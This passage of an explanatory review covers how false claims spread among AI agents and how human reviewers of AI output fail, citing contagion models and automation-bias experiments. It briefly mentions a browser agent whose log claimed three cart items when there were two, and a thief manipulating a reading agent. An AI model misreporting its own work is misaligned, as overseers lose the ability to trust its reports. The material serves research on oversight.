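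In disease models, unlike threshold models, an infected contact is equally dangerous however many healthy contacts a person has, so extra links can only help a disease spread. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that both kinds of model have a tipping point at one divided by the average number of links. A disease spreads when its infection rate is above that value, while a threshold cascade spreads when the threshold is below it. Adding links lowers the value, so epidemics spread more easily and threshold cascades less easily. A bank that gives its clerks more colleagues to consult may make a bad habit more or less likely to spread, depending on how clerks respond to one another.

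According to the same review, a network is also less stable when thresholds differ from node to node. Even if most clerks are hard to persuade, a cascade can start among a few who are easy to persuade and happen to work together.

*Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) observes that cascades in Watts's model start from one local event and take off almost at once. In some real cases, thresholds matter, but people also adopt a behaviour without prompting from their contacts, and the behaviour spreads differently. Researchers have adapted the model by starting it with many active nodes. That version is a better fit for a bad update to an AI model, because the update can mislead every clerk in the bank on the same morning.

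### Interdependent networks

In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Each node has one partner in the other network, and it works only if that partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

Failures can travel back and forth between a power grid and the communications network that controls it. If a storm knocks out some power stations, the control centres they supply lose power. This splits the communications network, and the centres cut off from its main part stop working too. The power stations that relied on those centres then shut down, which breaks up the grid further.

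To see why the end can come abruptly, start with a single random network. Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the first blow, *k* the average number of links per node before it, and *P* the share of nodes that still work as part of the main body. Then

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)).

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the main body. As the first blow gets larger, *P* shrinks smoothly to zero. With two interdependent networks, a node needs such a link and so does its partner, so the bracket appears twice:

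*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

When the main body is small, a node has only a small chance of being linked to it, and the chance that the node and its partner are both linked is the square of that. A small main body therefore cannot sustain itself, so the system collapses abruptly instead of shrinking gradually to nothing.

With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected group of working nodes until the initial failure removes 75% of all nodes. For the interdependent pair, the limit is about 39%. Just below that limit, about 31% of the nodes still work, but a slightly larger initial failure leaves none working. An operator who watches the share of working nodes would get little warning of the collapse.

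The collapse depends on the strict assumption that every node stops when its partner does. A node that can manage without its partner needs only one link to the main body, so a small main body can survive if there are enough such nodes. Clerks have this effect if they can still handle urgent payments by hand when the agents they normally rely on go down.

Heidari (2026), in *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System*, adapts both models to about 8,200 energy projects waiting to connect to the American grid. When a developer withdraws a project, the remaining projects have to pay its share of the grid upgrades, and some of them may withdraw too. In Heidari's simulation, with an average of 3 to 10 links per project, each initial withdrawal led to another 1 to 1.5 on average. With 20 links, an initial loss of 10% of the projects grew to 97.7%. This is the opposite of Watts's result, in which many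 links make a node harder to tip. The collapse disappeared when Heidari divided the costs pro rata, so it depended as much on the assumed cost-sharing rule as on the number of links.

Heidari also looked for contagion in the project records. Withdrawals clustered in time in all seven regions, but a deadline or price change that affects many projects at once could also cause this clustering. The excess of joint withdrawals among projects in the same cohort is more specific evidence of contagion, but it was small (0.5 to 1.8 percentage points) and statistically significant in only four regions.

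### A false claim among AI agents

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the mathematics of epidemics to AI agents. It follows one false claim, such as a wrong account number, through a group of agents that exchange messages in rounds. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it, but not if it quotes the claim only to reject it.

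Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. The adoption rate β is the probability that one message containing the claim persuades an agent that reads it. The correction rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim between one round and the next, whether through its own checking or through outside verification. The model is

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))],

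where the product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers those that pick it up. If β is 0.3 and an agent reads two others that both hold the claim, it escapes both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it adopts the claim with probability 0.51. The calculation treats the two messages as independent attempts at persuasion.

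At the start, when few agents hold the claim, the equation becomes simpler. The factor (1 − *s*ᵢ) is close to 1, and the chance of adoption is close to β times the sum of the probabilities for the agents that agent *i* reads. So

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) ≈ (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + β × (sum of *s*ⱼ(*t*)).

What happens next depends on the topology, the pattern of who passes information to whom. In a two-way star, a hub exchanges messages with four other agents, which read only the hub. If the hub holds the claim with probability 2% and each of the others with 1%, the hub reads a total of 4% and each of the others reads 2%. Every agent reads twice its starting probability. This multiplier is the largest eigenvalue of the network, written ρ, so ρ is 2 for the five-agent star. In a full mesh, all five agents read one another. If each starts at 1%, each reads a total of 4%, so ρ is 4.

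In each early round, the claim therefore grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ. This factor is greater than 1 exactly when βρ is greater than δ, the criterion Xie and colleagues derive.

With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.4, the claim grows by a factor of 1.2 per round in the star and 1.8 in the mesh. Halving β to 0.15 reduces these factors to 0.9 and 1.2, so the claim dies out in the star but still spreads in the mesh. To stop the claim in the mesh, the designer would have to reduce β below 0.1, raise δ or remove links.

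The criterion fails for a one-way chain, one of the most common arrangements. The eigenvalue measures whether an error grows as it circulates, so it is 0 for a chain, where errors never return to an earlier agent, even though they can still travel from one end to the other. If each agent in a chain of five passes on a wrong number nine times in ten, the number reaches the last agent about two times in three. The bank's payment desk is such a chain, and one pass along it is enough to send the money to the wrong account.

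Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each topology. In each run, they gave one agent a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. They then chose the β and δ that best reproduced the average curve.

| Five agents | Eigenvalue ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ − δ | Final share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
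| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.46 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | −0.005 | 92% |

By the criterion, the chain should have been safe, yet the codeword reached 92% of its agents.

The close match between the fitted and observed curves is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because each curve offered only four points of comparison and the researchers could adjust two parameters. Xie and colleagues interpret β as the agents' susceptibility, separate from the topology. If so, β should be similar in all three groups, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. Copying a codeword is also much simpler than accepting a false claim. When the team fitted the model to logs from their attack experiments on six agent frameworks, the mean squared error was 0.029, or a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

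The correction rate was close to zero almost everywhere, and in the attack logs it never exceeded 0.02. If agents hardly ever correct themselves, nearly any loop amplifies an error, so the criterion doesn't help a designer choose between topologies.

The sign of βρ − δ also matters less than its size. When Xie and colleagues put a strict filter between the agents in a star, the value fell from 0.65 to 0.07 and the final share of infected agents fell from 80% to 4%. By the criterion, this group still amplifies errors, but at 7% growth a round an error takes about ten rounds to double, and many tasks finish sooner. In a mesh, a fast filter and a strict one both gave a value of 0.15, but the final share was 17% with the fast filter and 8% with the strict one. Xie and colleagues describe the related ratio βρ/δ as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

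### Adding up the paths

Chains are easier to handle if the model adds up what each path contributes to the final result. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, do this with a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). They run a workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. A separate language model compares the runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It scores factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance separately.

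Yu and colleagues use many such pairs to estimate two sets of multipliers for each agent. The first set describes how changes in upstream messages alter the agent's input, and the second describes how changes in that input alter its output. A path's contribution is the product of the multipliers along it.

If a single number describes each step at the payment desk, a change in the customer's letter might produce a change 0.8 times as large in the reading agent's record. If the proposing agent passes on half of that change, this path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the proposing agent also reads the letter itself, that second path might add 0.15, for a total of 0.55.

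For a larger group, the multipliers for single links go into a matrix *W*. The matrix *W*² then contains the contributions of all paths with two links, *W*³ those with three, and so on. REPA adds them:

*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ,

where *L* is the number of links in the longest path and *I*, the identity matrix, stands for changes that have not yet crossed a link. In a one-way chain of five agents, *W*⁵ is zero because no path has five links, and this is also why the eigenvalue is zero. But the lower powers are not zero, and they describe the error moving down the chain. If agents send work back for revision, REPA counts each round as a new set of nodes, so the sum still comes to an end.

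Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen language models in six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a mesh. They used questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They estimated the multipliers on one set of questions, then made predictions for another set using only the workflow and the size of the change where the error entered. They compared the predicted and measured effects by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put every condition in the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one and ignores the agents in between.

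REPA predicted the size of the effects only slightly better than direct regression did, with an average error between 0.22 and 0.24, against 0.25 or 0.26. Some of its advantage in ranking may also come from extra information. REPA used different multipliers for errors in the shared input and errors that entered at one agent, whereas direct regression used one equation for both. This distinction mattered because, averaged over the workflows, errors in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, and errors at one agent by only about 2 to 4. A fairer comparison would include where the error entered as a variable in the regression.

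Across ten subject areas and question sets, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. A high rank correlation did not guarantee an accurate estimate of size. Questions about DNA had a correlation of 0.93 and an average error of 0.02, while those about photosynthesis had a correlation of 0.82 and an average error of 0.39. The scoring was not fully blind, because the model that compared the runs was given information about the planted error and instructed to ignore it. The scores also measure how much an answer changed, not the probability that it is wrong.

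A designer may need only the ranking, for example to decide which agent to help first. Yu and colleagues used REPA to choose one agent in each workflow and gave it documents retrieved for the question. Compared with using no documents, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and token use by 16%. It was also more accurate on all three models than giving the documents to the agents at the start of the workflow, and it used fewer tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to the chosen one. It was more accurate by 2 points on one model and by a larger margin on another, but 4 points less accurate on the third.

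That experiment did not include an agent chosen at random, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from REPA's choice. Yu and colleagues did include a random choice in a repair experiment. They disabled some of the agents' functions, which reduced accuracy from 0.32 to 0.17, and allowed each method to restore one agent. Restoring the agent REPA chose brought accuracy back to 0.31, closer to normal than restoring a random agent, the last agent in the workflow or the agent whose output had changed most.

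### Shared agents in finance

The models described so far start with an error in one place. If many firms use the same language model, the same error can start in all of them at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive the consequences for a large "fleet" of AI agents. Both work for the US Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

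The first result concerns common-cause failure. Suppose each agent's own mistakes cause an average of $2 of harm a month, and a flaw in the shared model adds $100 of harm per agent in one month out of a hundred. The long-run average is $3 per agent each month. Financial regulators also look at expected shortfall, the average over the worst 5% of months. One in five of those months contains the shared failure, which adds an average of $20 per agent. Adding agents evens out their separate mistakes but doesn't reduce the harm per agent from the shared failure, so expected shortfall never falls below $22 per agent, however large the fleet becomes. Without the shared flaw, it would approach $2 as the fleet grows.

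The second result concerns contagion between agents. If each agent has links to *c* others on average, and a fault crosses each link with probability *q*, then *b* = *cq* is the average number of agents that one faulty agent infects. Below 1, an outbreak stays small. Above 1, it can reach a share *S* of the fleet, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−*bS*).

This is the earlier equation for a single network, with every node intact at the start and *b* in place of *k*. With ten links and a 20% chance of transmission (*q*), *b* is 2 and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Using a mix of models makes a fault less likely to transfer, which might reduce *q* to 8% and bring *b* below 1. Dividing the fleet into four isolated segments limits an outbreak to about 20% of the fleet if it starts in only one segment, but an attacker who can start it in all four can still reach about 80%.

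Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents influence one another. Each agent's harm rises by a fraction λ of its peers' average harm, which multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.5, all the figures double, so the $22 becomes $44. Without a shared shock, imitation raises the average but creates no bad months in a large fleet, because the agents' separate mistakes still cancel out.

That changes if agents defer to one another more under stress. If λ is 0.2 in calm months and 0.8 in a market panic, average harm rises from $2.50 to $10 across the whole fleet at the same time. This happens even if the agents all run on different models, because they all face the same panic. Nagaraj and Lee suggest designing agents that do not become more deferential under stress, or dividing them into groups that face separate conditions.

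Agents can also persuade each other without any technical fault, for example when one sends another a plausible request. Under certain conditions, the effects of the two routes add up. If each faulty agent infects 0.7 others through software and persuades 0.6 more through messages, the total is 1.3. A bank that checked only its software links would wrongly think it was safely below 1.

Nagaraj and Lee's main policy conclusion is that monitoring cannot remove the risk of irreversible harm across a fleet, so firms have to limit their dependence on any single model in advance. For actions that really are irreversible, this follows almost directly from their assumption that detection comes only after the action. But in practice designers have some control over what is irreversible, as with the payment desk's five o'clock hold, so the conclusion applies fully only where no such delay is possible.

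All the numbers in Nagaraj and Lee's paper are illustrative, and they describe measuring the real values as the central open problem. Records of failures may not be enough to do this, because agents that fail together may be copying each other or may share a weakness. Heidari's data on withdrawn energy projects are similarly ambiguous.

### When some of the nodes are people

Xie and colleagues and Yu and colleagues measured values only for language models. To add the bank's clerk to one of these networks, an analyst would need to know how often the clerk checks, how much work the clerk can handle and what it takes for the clerk to object.

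Speed alone can decide whether an error spreads. In the first star example, a false claim grew by 20% a round. Suppose a clerk removes 80% of the errors every eight rounds. Over eight rounds the errors multiply by 4.3, and the clerk reduces them to 0.86 times their original number, so they gradually die out. If the clerk checks every ten rounds with the same accuracy, the errors multiply by 6.2 and the clerk reduces them to 1.24 times their original number, so they keep growing. Faster agents could have the same effect as less frequent checks, because they would complete more rounds between the clerk's visits.

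Limited capacity creates a tipping point that a constant δ cannot represent. Suppose the number of wrong records grows by 20% an hour and the clerks can correct at most ten an hour. If there are 40 wrong records, eight more appear in the next hour and the backlog shrinks. If there are 60, twelve more appear and the backlog grows. The desk can recover from small batches of errors for months and then fail after one batch of more than 50. Xie and colleagues' criterion would not reveal this, since it describes only the early stage of an outbreak and assumes that the correction rate stays constant as errors accumulate.

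It is also unclear which rule describes a person's willingness to object. Under Xie and colleagues' rule with β = 0.3, a clerk who sees advice from four agents accepts a false claim with probability 30% if one agent makes it, 51% if two do, 66% if three do and 76% if all four do. Under Watts's rule with a threshold of one half, the clerk always rejects a claim from one or two agents and always accepts it from three or four. If three agents are mistaken, correcting one would eliminate the risk under Watts's rule but only lower it from 66% to 51% under Xie and colleagues' rule. Researchers could test which rule fits better by varying how many agents support a wrong proposal and counting how often clerks approve it.

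People also communicate through channels that are missing from the model. Xie and colleagues build their network from records of which messages each agent receives, so it would omit a clerk's phone call to a customer to check a doubtful account number, even though that call may be the most important link in the system.

There is some evidence on human decisions. Heidari cites figures that put the average estimated cost of connecting to the grid at $373 per kilowatt for withdrawn projects and $73 for completed ones. She suggests that Johnston, Liu and Yang's economic model of developers' decisions could in principle supply the threshold at which developers give up. But developers weigh costs over several months, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a clerk decides with 20 seconds for each case.

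Experiments on automation bias come closer, because they measure how often people catch a wrong suggestion. That proportion could serve as a value of δ for one task at one workload. Modelers would also need to measure how it changes as the queue grows and as more agents agree with the wrong answer. Deference between people needs a separate experiment. If several clerks approve the same wrong payment details on the same day, they may have followed one another or all trusted the same misleading screen. A bank could separate the two explanations by showing colleagues' earlier decisions to a random half of its clerks and comparing how many planted errors each half approves.

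## Experiments on people who check AI output

Many organisations rely on a person to stop an AI component's mistakes before they do harm. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to doubt this arrangement. When engineers automate the routine parts of a job, they leave people to watch for the machine's mistakes, and people are poor at that kind of watching. Bainbridge added that people who no longer do the work get less of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails (recounted in Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, *Looks Fine to Me*, 2026).

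The clerk at the payment desk is in this position. Before the bank installed the agents, the clerk read each letter to find the account number. Now the clerk reads proposals, nearly all of them correct, and has to notice the few that are wrong.

In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) divides automation bias into commission errors (following a wrong suggestion) and omission errors (missing what the AI did not flag). A clerk makes a commission error by approving the crossed-out number with the letter open on the screen, and an omission error by overlooking a customer's second request because the reading agent left it out of the record. Researchers can measure both by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

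### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the best-known of the earlier experiments, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

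Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

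The figures of around 80% describe accuracy with correct advice, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* explains, so the gap combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it does not show how large the effect is in routine screening.

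*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has a cleaner comparison, because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they worked alone. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With so few readers, this may be chance. It may also matter that a reader can look at the spot the AI has marked and recognise a harmless vessel, while a suggested category for a whole image has no single spot to check.

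A missing warning can also mislead. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The test set contained far more AI errors than normal work would, but the comparison is with unaided reading, so the AI caused the fall. On the payment desk, a record without a warning flag might have the same effect on a clerk's attention.

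People also over-rely on advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the reading agent with a confident colleague would not necessarily make the clerk more careful.

### Doctors who consult language models

In these radiology experiments, the AI's suggestion was already on the screen. Doctors usually choose whether to consult a language model, and making that choice might make them more critical of its answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this situation, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and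 how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unmodified, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors given the unmodified recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases would be about 28 points.

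The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* and planted no errors. Sánchez reports that 50 American doctors had a median score of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but tested neither explanation. Together, the two trials suggest that reviewers can fail both by accepting wrong output and by rejecting or ignoring correct output.

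The largest trial took place in real consultations, and its results look more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospital centres in western China to three groups. Two groups talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, one of them with help from staff, and the third did not. The 111 specialists read the chatbot's report, which included a preliminary diagnosis, for about 15 seconds before meeting the patient. Tao and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could distinguish doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on those who had not. It did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.57, *P* = 0.81), which they took as "compelling evidence" that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

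That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence that the doctors caught the chatbot's errors. The reports and the notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, but this doesn't show whether the doctors copied the diagnosis or reached it independently. If the chatbot was wrong in 5% of cases and the doctors copied every one of those errors, only about 35 notes in a group of 691 patients would change, and a classifier searching for general differences could easily miss them. Planting errors would have shown whether the doctors caught them, but researchers cannot ethically mislead doctors about real patients.

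The specialists could also question and examine the patient, which gave them information that many reviewers lack. The clerk at the payment desk has nothing comparable if the screen shows only the agents' record.

### People who oversee AI agents

A person who oversees an agent has to judge a whole piece of work, often without having watched the agent do it. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made it fail the automatic checks in two others. In the last two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

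Participants readily noticed the defects that the checks exposed. But of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, they repaired the code in 28 and handed it over with the defect in 43. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participants did more than run the required checks, but what they did often could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error, nor would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

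Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of 71 reviews got. In 23, participants made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they tested a risk connected with the requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread the evidence in five of the 35 cases, recognised the defect but failed to repair it in four, and repaired it in the other 26. Two more repairs came from other forms of checking. A manager who counted opened files or completed tests would have recorded nearly all 71 reviews as done.

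Participants were almost as confident after failed reviews as after successful ones, so asking them how sure they were would not have identified the failures. Time spent on the task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so these figures do not show that longer reviews would have caught more defects.

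A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct output came in between. Only six people supplied those 11 cases, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds in larger studies, a single correct output is enough to undo much of the caution that a visible failure creates.

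One possible remedy is to give the reviewer a better account of the agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with three studies of 12 people each. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots. In the first study, participants found this record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One participant asked the agent to order pizza and believed its log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

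The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification. The third study tested a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy improved by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. Participants still missed errors, and when they did, they were more confident in the agent than they had been with the old interface. The study had only 12 participants, too few to reliably detect a moderate gain in accuracy, so the new design may still be better.

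People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The payment desk's proposing agent also follows a reasonable process when it logically derives a correction from the wrong account number. Describing its steps would make the proposal more persuasive without revealing that the number was wrong from the start.

### What a review step adds

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of its errors misses one-fifth of them, which leaves errors in 1% of all cases. A reviewer who catches only 20% leaves errors in 4%. Inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment performed at about that level, choosing the right category for about 20% of images with a wrong suggestion. The participants who oversaw the coding agent repaired 39% of the silent defects.

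The catch rate leaves out what happens in the other 95% of cases, where the AI is right. There a reviewer can do damage by changing a correct answer. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *r* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*.

With *e* at 5% and *c* at 80%, a reviewer who changes more than 4.2% of the correct answers to wrong ones adds more errors than they fix. If *c* is only 20%, the limit is about 1.1%.

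A fair comparison also has to include the help the AI can give in the 95% of cases it gets right. Suppose someone working without AI gets 10% of cases wrong, spread evenly, and that with AI the same person changes 2% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the errors would be as follows.

| | Errors in the 950 cases where the AI is right | Errors in the 50 cases where the AI is wrong | Total errors |
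|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| AI without a reviewer | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| AI with a reviewer who catches 80% | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| AI with a reviewer who catches 20% | 19 | 40 | 59 |

The weak reviewer makes eight times as many errors as an unaided person in the 50 cases where the AI is wrong, which is severe automation bias. Total errors still fall from 100 to 59, because the AI prevents 76 errors in the other cases, but the AI would make only 50 errors with no reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments also found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, though this does not mean that people do worse with AI than without it.

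Whether AI helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. In this example, the weak reviewer would do better without AI if it erred in more than about 10% of cases. Researchers who plant errors usually use much higher rates, such as 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment and 50% for the doctors given flawed recommendations. People who do worse overall with AI in such an experiment would therefore not necessarily do worse with a more accurate system.

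The balance also depends on what each error costs. The weak reviewer avoids 76 errors and makes 35 new ones, so the bank loses money overall if a new error costs more than about twice as much as an avoided one. That could well happen at the payment desk, because many of a clerk's own mistakes would come back as returned payments, while a thief who manipulates the reading agent picks a large payment and an account from which the money will quickly be moved.

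Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured both the gains and the losses from an AI assistant in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with the assistant and some without any diagnostic aid. For each consultation, the doctor could submit up to three diagnoses. These included the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it.

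The assistant also generated suggestions when the doctors could not see them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09). The 38.8% matters for every experiment of this kind because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so a person who agrees with a wrong suggestion has not necessarily followed it. For the same reason, a human reviewer is less independent of the AI than under the table's assumption that errors are spread evenly. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, so other teams should repeat the test.

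The most convincing evidence of a net gain comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had breast screening with either AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If they had also overlooked many cancers that the AI failed to mark, more women should have been diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. There was no sign of this, as the rate of these diagnoses was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Radiologists may still have had some automation bias, but any losses it caused were smaller than the gains.

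Sánchez suggests a reason AI helped in screening but hardly at all with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can quickly check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of the trials tested this idea, but it fits the coding results, where participants had to work out for themselves which test would expose the defect.

### Remedies for over-reliance

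Explanations are the usual proposal for helping people check AI output. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and from the list (2.5 points) were small enough to be due to chance.

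Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice do not clearly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. The reasoning group also had better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with written reasoning and 75% without it. Reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct. The advantage was no longer significant among cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, but this comparison left out the cases in which the format could make the most difference. Overall, the experiment gives stronger evidence that reasoning improves the total score than that it protects against errors.

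Doctors list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. But when the first diagnosis on the list and its explanation were wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 80% of cases. The formats failed on different cases, so comparisons between them are inexact, but the list can't have done much to make radiologists consider the alternatives.

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who reported that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance. But a first judgement does not protect people who then abandon it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some of those who changed a category said that the AI had pointed out something they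 had overlooked, and others said that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents became surer without changing the category, the main reason was trust in the AI, and they had not necessarily seen anything new.

The payment desk's typing rule is a stricter version of this remedy. The clerk enters the account number from the letter before seeing the agent's, and cannot quietly drop that first answer because a mismatch stops the payment. The bank also gets a record of what the clerk would have decided alone, so it can count how often the agent would have corrected or misled the clerk. But the rule takes time even for a single field, and for a long legal letter or a large piece of code, an independent judgement can mean doing the whole job again.

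The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. The doctors in Pakistan lost accuracy despite 20 hours of training, but every participant had taken the course, as Sánchez points out, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. In the coding study, skill in Python seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are rough.

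Feedback may work better than general warnings. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. More of their checks led them to recognise the defect, though they did not check more often. Practice could also explain some of the improvement. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". A clerk who goes months without encountering a defect might lose that suspicion.

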